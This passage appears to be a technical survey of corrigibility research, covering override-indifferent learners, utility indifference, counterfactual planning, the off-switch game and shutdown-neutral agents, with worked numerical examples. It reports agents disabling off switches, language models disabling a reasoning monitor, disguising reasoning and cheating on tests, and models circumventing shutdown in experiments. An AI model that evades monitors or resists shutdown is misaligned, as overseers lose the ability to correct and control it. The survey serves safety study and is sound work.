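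The escape works only if the override in each state depends on the policy only through how likely the agent is to select each action in that state. The whisky example meets this condition. The example of the supervisor with the simulation doesn't, because the result of selecting "complete" in reality can depend on what the agent would do in the simulation, and no fixed rule for moving from one state to the next can capture that.

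Designers also have to know where each override comes from. The agent won't learn to protect its motor if they record a motor fault as supervision, and it may learn to resist supervision that they record as a fault.

### Actions that are sometimes unavailable

An override can also just rule out certain actions. In that case, Langlois and Everitt set

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise

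where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. Suppose an agent disables its switch with probability 0.5, works with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.2. If disabling the switch is forbidden, it works with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. If it were certain to select the forbidden action, Z would be 0 and the formula would be undefined, so somebody would have to specify a substitute.

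Q-learning can overvalue a state where a good action is often unavailable. Suppose a robot can deliver a package by lift, which is worth 10, or by the stairs beside it, which is worth 6. The lift works one day in ten, and the robot takes the stairs when the lift is broken, so going to the lift is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. But Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the new state, so it values going there at 10. The robot would therefore choose the lift over another route worth 9.

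The robot avoids this mistake if its state includes whether the lift is working and it takes the maximum only over available actions. The state "at a working lift" is then worth 10, and "at a broken lift" is worth 6. The robot learns the correct average of 6.4 from experience, without separately estimating the availability p.

The same correction is risky for restrictions that operators impose on purpose. If the agent learns that an unlocked control room is worth more than a locked one, it has a reason to get the door unlocked. Treating the lock as an override removes this reason, but the agent may then keep going to the control room and selecting the forbidden action, which is harmless only as long as the lock holds.

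Experience can't correct an agent's estimate for an action that is never available, just as it can't for an action the agent never tries. A robot that starts with a high estimate for a lift that never works may keep going back to it.

### Testing whether a learner responds to overrides

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that applies to these learners. Under this test, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. To test whether an agent responds to overrides, we can change the override rule, let the agent learn again, and see whether its policy changes.

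Their causal models include an extra variable for each ordinary one, representing the mechanism that determines it. In their model of Langlois and Everitt's problem, an arrow runs from the override's mechanism to the agent's decision rule, because an agent that ignores overrides generally gets less reward. But the analysis assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and a Q-learning agent with overrides doesn't. Changing the override rule shouldn't change its final policy, so the test should find no such arrow.

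Kenton and colleagues also correct Langlois and Everitt's diagram, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before acting. The agent sees only the state, and its policy reflects the override rule because the agent has learned from earlier episodes.

They also doubt more broadly that incentives can be read from such diagrams, because one diagram can have interpretations that support different conclusions. They trust the method only when no mechanism, except those behind the agent's decisions, responds to anything else in the model. Supervisors who revise their rules after watching the agent would break this condition. The Q-learning result is safer than conclusions drawn from the diagrams, because its proof relies on an equation that doesn't contain the override rule.

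### Policy gradients and language models

Developers often train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, a policy-gradient method, pressed the button. An interruption lowers the rewards that follow earlier actions, so training makes actions that prevent interruptions more likely.

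Langlois and Everitt tested another policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1. The override favours whichever levers the agent is less likely to select:

P_A(a | π) ∝ exp(−3π(a))

An agent that always selects the best lever actually pulls it only about 2% of the time and earns −0.46 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa did this in 100 runs each. The evolution strategy learned to select mostly the worst lever, which earned it 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the best and middle levers and earned −0.54, less than Q-learning and Sarsa, which ignored the override. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE can behave differently from all the other methods, but they leave a precise account to future work.

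These experiments used small grids and simple choices, so they don't show how a language model would respond to overrides. But they give no reason to expect a language model trained with policy gradients to share Q-learning's indifference. If a monitor replaces the model's risky tool calls with harmless ones during training, and the training method credits the model's own call with the reward that follows, the monitor is in effect part of the environment. The model can then learn to write calls that get past it. Leaving the replaced calls out of training could introduce the kind of bias Orseau and Armstrong warn about. Even if a method removed the influence of overrides on training, a language model might still get past the monitor, because it can read about the monitor in its instructions and plan around it.

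## Compensating an agent for being shut down

Q-learning makes an agent indifferent to shutdown as a by-product of how it updates its estimates. A designer can also write this indifference into the agent's utility function. When operators shut the agent down, the function credits it with the utility it would otherwise have got, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with the shutdown. Researchers call this *utility indifference*. The compensation is only a number in the utility function.

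In the off-switch example, suppose a shutdown brings compensation of 10, the value of the finished task. Working is then worth 10 whether or not the operators step in. Trying to disable the switch still subtracts 1, so it is worth 9 whether it succeeds and the agent finishes the task or it fails and the agent is compensated. The agent therefore keeps working whatever the success probability q, even if a weaker lock makes the switch easier to disable.

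### Setting the amount

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. They list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause presses. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Within these limits, it should pursue its normal goal.

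A fixed reward for shutting down can be too small or too large. With no reward and q at 0.8, disabling the switch is worth 7 and working is worth 6, so the agent tampers. With a reward of 20, working is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, but making shutdown certain is worth 19, after subtracting 1 for provoking it. The agent might then deliberately cause harm to get people to press the button. A reward that is right today also becomes too small if the agent's prospects improve, for instance because it wins a lottery.

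Soares and colleagues therefore let the amount vary with the agent's prospects. In their model, the agent takes an action a, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. U_N is the utility function for its normal goal, and U_S is one that rewards shutting down properly. The agent's overall utility is U_N if nobody presses, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

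The first term gives the agent the utility it would expect if nobody pressed. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so that this utility isn't counted twice. After a press, f(a) is fixed, so the agent does whatever is best by U_S and shuts down. Before a press, the agent values every action at E[U_N | no press, a], whether or not a press follows. It therefore won't accept any loss in U_N just to change the chance of a press.

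### Three meanings of "without the press"

The agent receives what it would have got if nobody had pressed the shutdown button, but that can mean several things. Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound and worth 10, or faulty and worth 2. People inspect it and press the button only if it is faulty.

- *Conditional compensation* is the project's value given that nobody presses. If nobody presses, the project must be sound, so the agent gets 10.
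- *Average compensation* is the project's value under an intervention that prevents the press before anybody knows whether the project is sound. The intervention cuts the link between the fault and the press, so the agent gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- *Matched compensation* is what the project would have been worth in the very cases where people pressed, if they hadn't. They pressed because of the fault, so the agent gets 2.

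The agent gets 10 half the time, when the project is sound, and the compensation the other half. Its expected payoff is therefore 10, 8 or 6, depending on the compensation, compared with 6 if nobody ever presses. The table also shows what happens if people press in other circumstances.

| When people press | Conditional | Average | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only if the project is faulty | 10 | 8 | 6 |
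| Only if the project is sound | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| On the toss of a coin | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always | Undefined | 6 | 6 |

With conditional compensation, the agent would give up as much as 4 for a device that presses the button whenever the project is faulty. With average compensation, it would give up as much as 2, because a press replaces the value of a faulty project with that of an average one. It would also give something up to stop people from pressing when the project is sound. Only matched compensation makes the total 6 in every row, so the agent has no reason to arrange or prevent presses.

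The formula in *Corrigibility* uses conditional compensation, which can give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown, as Soares and colleagues themselves found. In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Building the arm is worth 10 under the formula, which counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in those cases the coin landed heads. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button.

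Lewis complained that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", or choosing an act because it would be a good sign, even though it doesn't bring about anything good. Building the arm is an example, since it doesn't make the coin any more likely to land heads. Arbital's wiki article *Utility indifference* describes a similar flaw in an agent that always gives its normal goal a weight of 75% and the shutdown goal 25%. If an asteroid is approaching, this agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits. Impacts then occur only in cases where the button is pressed, so the part of its score for the normal goal looks excellent.

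Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but leave the details to future work. The table shows that counterfactual reasoning isn't enough by itself, because average compensation uses an intervention and still leaves half of the incentive in place. The supposition also has to hold fixed whatever led people to press the button.

### Trying to match the cases

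The earliest proposal was already close to matched compensation. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. He groups possible worlds that have the same history up to some event, such as the explosion. Within each group, he adjusts the utilities so that worlds with the event are worth as much on average as worlds without it. This compares a pressed button on a faulty project only with an unpressed one on a faulty project, which gives 2.

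But if people always press when a project is faulty, the group contains no possible world without a press, and the average is 0/0. Armstrong notes this danger and recommends using an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability doesn't depend on anything earlier. A press doesn't meet that condition when its probability depends on whether somebody has just found a fault.

One repair is to give the button a tiny chance of failing. *Indifference utility functions*, a blog post, defines the compensation as

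E[U_N | press, change fails] − E[U_S | press, change goes through]

where the "change" is the switch to the shutdown goal. Since people have pressed in both cases, the project is faulty in both, and the first term should be 2.

The agent may still not be indifferent to the button being pressed, because people react when a button doesn't work. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out that they would try again, panic or look for other ways to shut the agent down. Suppose they would wreck the faulty project, leaving it worth 0. The compensation is then 0, and the agent's total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That is less than the 6 it gets if nobody presses, so it would give up as much as 1 in value to prevent presses. Comparing people who press with people who choose not to would avoid these reactions, but people who choose not to press usually have sound projects,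 which brings back the incentive to manage the news. *All the indifference designs* describes the same dilemma.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work out the compensation from the history that the agent has actually observed. When an agent switches from reward R to reward R′, it receives a one-off *corrective reward*:

C = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

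The history up to just after the switch is h. V\*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect from R if it carried on from there, and V(R′, h) is what it expects from R′. If h includes a press that reveals the fault, the first term is 2. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards.

Their example is a robot that works at the door of a concert and later at the bar. At the door, it gives wristbands to guests who seem old enough to drink. It loses 1 point for asking to see a guest's ID, and 1 point if a human, who checks 1% of guests at random, finds that it made a mistake. At the bar, it gains 1 point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to somebody without one. Half of the guests are adults, and judging age by looks is right two thirds of the time. The robot earns about 0.5 points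 per guest if it judges by looks, and 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband. With the corrective reward, extra wristbands no longer raise its total, so it judges by looks at the door and still serves whoever has a wristband at the bar.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider making the bar reward depend on something the robot can't influence. The reward could depend on whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID, which depends only on the guest's age. This works at a concert, but the real wristband no longer controls the robot, so the method doesn't suit a button that people actually need to press. Alternatively, the reward could count only the guests whom a human checks. The robot can't affect which guests those are and usually can't identify them, so it has to treat every guest as if that guest counted.

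*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* applies the latter idea to the button. On rare occasions, a hidden mechanism holds the button up or pushes it down, and the agent cares only about those occasions. Pressing or guarding the button makes no difference then, so the agent does neither. This design scores the agent's whole utility under the intervention, not just the compensation. If nearly all the weight is on the occasions when the mechanism holds the button up, the project is worth 6 whenever people press, as with matched compensation.

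The drawback is that the agent acts as if the button had nothing to do with what people want. It would bet at poor odds that the button will stay up while somebody is pushing it. It also plans for cases where people push a stuck button and then resort to bombs, so it has a reason to manipulate them beforehand. A commenter on *Stop button towards a causal solution*, a later proposal, imagines an AI that locks the doors to its button. The AI explains that it cares only about presses caused by an outside intervention, and these people want to press the button for ordinary reasons.

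### Planning in a model without the button

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, replaces the compensation with a deliberately false model. His agent learns about the real world as accurately as it can but plans in an altered copy, which he calls the *planning world*. It finds the best action there and takes the same action in reality. In reality, pressing the stop button makes the agent do nothing from then on, but in the planning world the button has no effect and the agent carries on.

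In the off-switch example, the planning world gives 10 for working and 9 for disabling the switch, the same values that compensation gave, so the agent works. Holtman had earlier used a compensating term to build an agent whose reward function people can update through a terminal, and he reports that a counterfactual planner reproduces its behaviour exactly. He prefers the new version because designers can see from a diagram why it is safe, whereas the old one needed dense proofs.

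The false model removes the agent's incentive to use the terminal. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a reward of 10^10,000 per step. If it plans with an accurate model, it will try to use the terminal even if it has only a 1% chance of winning a fight with the people in its way. In the false model, the initial reward function applies to every later step, whatever anyone enters at the terminal. The agent therefore expects to gain nothing from the terminal and makes paperclips.

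A natural objection is that a clever enough agent would notice that the button could keep it from its goal, and would remove the button. Holtman replies that only the imaginary agent in the planning world pursues the goal, and that agent's button does nothing. The real agent just copies the imaginary agent's actions. This is a good reply for a program with a separate planning model that designers can edit, the kind of program Holtman thinks his designs fit most naturally. It offers little reassurance about a language model, which has no such part.

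False beliefs about the shutdown button can still lead an agent to make worse choices for its operators. Suppose an agent can choose a long task worth 10, with a 0.4 chance of being shut down before it finishes, or a short task worth 8 with no risk of shutdown. The long task has an expected value of only 6 to the operators, but the agent chooses it because it plans as if it will always finish. A compensated agent makes the same choice, because the compensation makes up for the value it would lose in a shutdown.

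An agent that wrongly models the button as useless can still correctly predict that people believe it works. Holtman gives the example of an agent that considers using threats to make people help it produce paperclips. Because the agent predicts that people will believe in the button, it expects the threat to be more effective if it first blocks their access to it. The agent then has a reason to seize the button, even though it treats the button as useless. It loses that reason only if it expects people always to reach the button first.

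In Holtman's earlier simulations with the terminal, the people in the planning world found that their corrections had no effect and attacked the agent. A real agent could then prepare for an attack that real people, with a working terminal, have no reason to make. Designers could give the people in the planning world better weapons so that the agent won't want to fight them. Holtman thinks this could help with most of his designs but might make the terminal agent more dangerous.

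An agent that ignores what the terminal does may still have a reason to make paperclips from its metal. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap nearby that is easier to get.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

An agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks, the agent won't use any resources to repair it, though Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair it or at least report the fault. Similarly, if a loose cable is about to trigger the button in the middle of a useful project, the agent has no reason to fix the cable or warn anyone.

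The neglect extends to whatever the agent builds. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button reduces that value by 0.01. U_S gives −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press and 0 if they stop. For machines that can't stop, the compensation is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent's total after a press is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. For machines that can stop, the total is 9.99. The agent therefore leaves out the stopping mechanism, and would do so however large the penalty was.

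Matching the cases doesn't help, because the corrective reward also subtracts what the agent expects after the switch. Soares and colleagues write that *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) avoids this failure, but that its agents still act as if they had incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles. Holtman writes that stopping every machine or program the agent might build is an unsolved problem. One of his safeguards halts the agent when its planning model predicts that it could achieve a suspiciously large amount. That may catch an agent before it starts a powerful helper, but it won't stop a helper that is already running.

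The right behaviour isn't obvious. An agent that put preserving its shutdown mechanism above all else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between two of their requirements, because an agent that uses any resources to keep its machines stoppable is no longer purely pursuing its normal goal.

The compensation may also fail if the agent can modify itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent could delete its corrective reward without gaining or losing expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. Armstrong warned in 2010 that an agent might leave the compensation intact and still defeat its purpose, for instance by raising the utility of defecting in situations that the compensation doesn't cover.

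*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) also raises a problem of timing. If the compensation equals the value the agent expects once it has reached the button, the agent may still find it worthwhile to avoid the button or modify itself so that it no longer has one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke defend these methods by pointing out that the methods work on goals nobody fully understands, and that a more capable agent would be just as indifferent. This is an advantage over a lock, which protects the switch only while q is low. But indifference only removes a motive to resist, so designers have to separately give the agent a motive to look after the controls.

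### Letting the agent refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a newer construction that tries to supply some of what is missing. It covers any change to an agent's goal that people request through an approved channel, with shutdown as a special case. The construction first lets the agent refuse such requests without penalty, so each action has one version that refuses the request and one that accepts it. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests.

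Hudson then gives the agent a new goal under which refusing doesn't pay. The reward for an action is

R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses

Q is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal, and δ is a small bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which it receives when it selects the action, before anything happens, so it has no future rewards to protect from a change of goal. The values for the off switch are as follows.

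| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept shutdown | 6 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the switch, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept shutdown | 10q − 1 | 9 + δ |

The agent works and accepts shutdown for any value of q. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. In the project example, the agent values the project at 6 however people use the button, because it calculates as if it would refuse to shut down.

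The method depends on the value of refusing, but a fully trained agent never refuses. Hudson therefore lets an accepting action count as an acceptance only some of the time during training, so the agent observes what happens when a request fails. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same results, so the agent can learn about both by taking either action.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first request, provided that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival and that outcomes depend on the agent's actions and not on which goal it has. To cover successors, the designer subtracts a large penalty for creating any agent that doesn't pass corrigibility on. This gives the agent a motive to avoid creating such agents, which compensation doesn't provide, but it assumes a known list of the actions that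 create them, and Hudson leaves a full definition of that list for later.

The requirement that the agent lose nothing by refusing also raises the problem of the failed press in another form. If people would respond to a refusal with bombs, the agent would lose a lot by refusing, so it would again have a reason to stop them from asking.

In a grid with an approved shutdown signal and an unapproved one, agents trained on the transformed goal usually disabled only the unapproved signal, as intended. Agents that had standard training, were rewarded for accepting updates, or were built to accept them almost never did this. In a second grid, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as transforming the goal.

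Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read the models' reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, as expected, because the method leaves the original goal unchanged.

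The effects are large, but they come from instructions in a prompt. The experiment didn't include a prompt that simply tells the models to leave the monitor alone, so it can't separate the effect of the transformation from ordinary obedience. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to make the behaviour more robust, and proposes this as the next experiment.

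## Deferring to people and declining to influence shutdown

An agent that expects compensation for a shutdown has no motive to resist it, but also no motive to keep its shutdown button working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with a positive reason to leave people in charge. The agent tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is, and it learns something about what they want from whether they switch it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different design, which removes the agent's preferences about when it shuts down and leaves its other goals unchanged.

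### The off-switch game

The game has a human and a robot. The robot has an action in mind whose utility to the human is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch and going ahead. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. If the human lets it go ahead, the result is worth U. If she switches it off, the result is worth 0.

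The robot's payoff is the human's utility, so it wants whatever is best for her. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. The value of deferring is therefore

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth the average, 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring is worth 8 more because Alice stops the bad bookings, which have probability 0.4 and an average value of −20.

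Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, a robot never does worse by deferring to them than by acting or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action's value could be either positive or negative, but the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. For example, if the robot thinks the value of a booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, booking at once has an expected value of 40. Deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the human would stop the booking if its value were negative.

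Deferring is worthwhile because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If a faulty switch blocked 40% of bookings at random, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the first case, so Rob should bypass the switch. Alice's preferences are the same whether or not Rob asks, so Rob's choice provides no evidence here. Conditional and counterfactual evaluation therefore both give waiting a value of 18.

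### When the human makes mistakes

People don't always know or say what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They show that when a robot is certain what a human wants, deferring to her is best only if she never makes a mistake.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, cover the cases in between. They treat a mistaken human as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her. Five numbers then determine what the robot should do: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. It follows from their proof that acting at once is better than deferring when

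P(good) × P(she blocks it | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she blocks it | bad) × average loss

The left side is the value lost through her mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the losses prevented by her correct ones. Her mistaken approvals don't affect this comparison, because the robot would have gone ahead anyway.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth. In the first case, booking at once is better if 18ε > 8(1 − ε), or ε is above about 31%. In the second, it is better if 40.5ε > 0.5(1 − ε), so an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough. Neth uses the second case to show that deference isn't guaranteed. For any error rate above 0, booking at once is better if Rob is confident enough that the booking is good.

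Neth also distinguishes deferring to someone from learning from them. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice and then deciding for itself is worth 40 to Rob, because Rob would book the hotel even if she said no. An agent can therefore value information about what people want and still overrule them.

The 1.2% threshold depends on Alice erring as often about a disastrous hotel as about a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. Under this model, Rob would keep deferring in the second case until Alice was wrong about 8% of the time, because most of her mistakes would be about hotels she hardly minds either way. This makes Neth's example less worrying for ordinary mistakes, but he also expects people to lie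 about their preferences or deceive themselves, and they may do that when the stakes are high.

His other argument is about a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which is the model for the case for deferring. Good proved that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But exact updating is generally too hard to compute, and a sensible agent would allow for faults in its own hardware. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse information because it could be misleading.

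Neth agrees that Rob is right to overrule an unreliable Alice, provided that Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the point of making Rob uncertain about human preferences was to spare designers from having to specify them correctly, and Neth thinks that specifying the right initial beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. If Rob is wrongly confident about a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, it may go ahead without asking.

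Deference can fail even if the human never errs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each player only part of the relevant information and proves that the AI may then have a reason to disable its switch. For example, Alice may sensibly reject a hotel because she hasn't seen a storm warning that Rob has seen and can't pass on. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another exception, which is that a robot able to learn from other sources what people want may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

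### If disabling the switch can fail

In the game, a robot that chooses to bypass the human always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that after a failed attempt Alice still gets to decide. In the first hotel case, the attempt is worth

10q + 18(1 − q) = 18 − 8q

This is below 18 for any q above 0, so the conclusion doesn't change. The better Rob is at getting past Alice, the less the attempt is worth, because when Rob succeeds, it loses the benefit of her judgement. If Alice shuts Rob down after a failed attempt, the attempt is worth 10q, which is lower still.

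The probability of success, q, matters once Rob trusts its own judgement more than Alice's. In the second case with a 2% error rate, acting is worth 40 and deferring is worth about 39.7. If failure carries no penalty, the attempt is worth making however small q is. If failure gets Rob shut down, the attempt is worth 40q, and Rob should defer unless q is above 0.99. At an error rate of 20%, deferring is worth 32.3 and the threshold falls to 0.81. An agent that assumes the attempt will succeed compares 40 with 32.3 and goes ahead whatever q is.

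A deferring agent that gets better at picking locks will keep deferring only while it thinks that people's vetoes do more good than harm. It may well be getting better at predicting people too, in which case it has less to learn from asking them.

### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) requires less of an agent than deference to people. He keeps only three of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent: it shuts down when the shutdown button is pressed, it does not try to influence whether the button is pressed, and it is otherwise useful. He then proves three theorems about why these requirements are difficult to meet.

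In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent leaves the button alone, it is pressed with probability g. Trying to prevent a press lowers this probability to f, which may be only slightly below g, so the theorem covers attempts that will probably fail. The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, it reliably tries to prevent the press, even if trying barely lowers the probability.

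The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, one way or the other. According to the third, patient agents will give something up to get the outcome they prefer, and more patient agents will give up more.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions how much this supports fears of catastrophe. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button and has no objection to the manipulation itself. Thorstad thinks some natural solutions reject that assumption. He also distinguishes what an agent wants from what it wants given a request. His example is a dog that wants to eat something foul but drops it when asked.

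Evidence on whether current systems resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it understood the request and had a strong reason to continue.

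### Comparing only lives of the same length

If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a lack of preference that remains after such improvements. Thornley calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a *trajectory*. He proposes that the agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition he calls "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

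He uses "preference" to mean a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that wants paperclips would always choose making 5 over making 4 if both runs last equally long. But it would choose at random between making 4 in a short run and making 5, or even 5 million, in a long one.

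This gives up *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley points out that ordinary tastes can violate it too. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, whether or not the mint has chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. You can't represent these choices by giving each flavour a single number. A large enough improvement to one ice cream would make you always choose it, whereas no improvement would make a POST agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another.

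Philosophers have argued that incomplete preferences let others exploit an agent through a series of trades, so a clever agent might complete its preferences. Thornley answers that resolute choice would protect the agent. He doesn't mind whether resolute choice is rational, as long as designers can build an agent that chooses this way.

### Ignoring the chance of early shutdown

Real agents usually choose between *lotteries*, which give each possible trajectory some probability, rather than between fixed trajectories. Resisting shutdown might make an early shutdown unlikely, and allowing it might make one almost certain, but early and late shutdown both remain possible in either case. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to the same set of shutdown times.

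Thornley gets from POST to a rule for lotteries by adding the principle that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. A POST agent has no preference between shutdown times, so it won't give anything up to make one more likely than another, a property Thornley calls *neutrality*.

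With some further conditions, neutrality becomes a way of scoring every option. An ordinary agent gives lottery X the value

Σ P(t | X) × u(X given shutdown at t)

where the sum runs over the possible shutdown times t. The neutral agent uses

Σ w(t) × u(X given shutdown at t)

The weights w(t) are fixed during training and are the same for every option. The agent can know that resisting makes early shutdown less likely, but this knowledge doesn't affect how it scores the options.

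The off-switch example shows the effect:

| Option | Value given early shutdown | Value given no early shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Try to disable the switch | −1 | 9 | 10q − 1 |

Working is better by 1 in both of the middle columns, so the neutral agent works for any weights and any q below 1, while an agent that maximises expected utility tries for the switch once q passes 0.7. If q is exactly 1, the attempt leaves no chance of early shutdown, so the two lotteries are no longer same-length and the neutral agent chooses between them at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never assigns probability 0 to a possible shutdown time, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

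The agent can still invest in the future. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Earning now is better by $1 if shutdown comes early, and waiting is better by $2 if it comes later, so with equal weights the agent waits. Designers can also choose weights that match a realistic chance of shutdown. Holtman's planner would pick the long task worth 10 over the safe short one worth 8. With a weight of 0.4 on early shutdown, the neutral agent scores the long task at 6 and the short one at 8, so it picks the short one.

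### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always pick the same action in the same situation. Thornley therefore gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, and doesn't let it see which lengths it chose before.

Suppose an agent chooses a short or long run in each of two rounds. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it chooses a length and 0.5 if it repeats that length. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 1.5 in total. An agent that tosses a coin repeats itself half the time, so it gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 on average. It can't do better by alternating, because it doesn't know which length it chose last time. The agent also gets more reward for doing well within each length, so the same training can teach it to be useful.

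Thornley reports that the method worked well when he and his co-authors tried it on simple reinforcement learning agents. That supports the claim that POST is trainable, but the agents chose between runs of known length. The safety argument also depends on a trained agent extending its indifference to lotteries and to unfamiliar ways of resisting shutdown. Thornley expects competent agents to meet the extra conditions without special training, but the experiments with simple agents don't test this.

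### What shutdown times reveal

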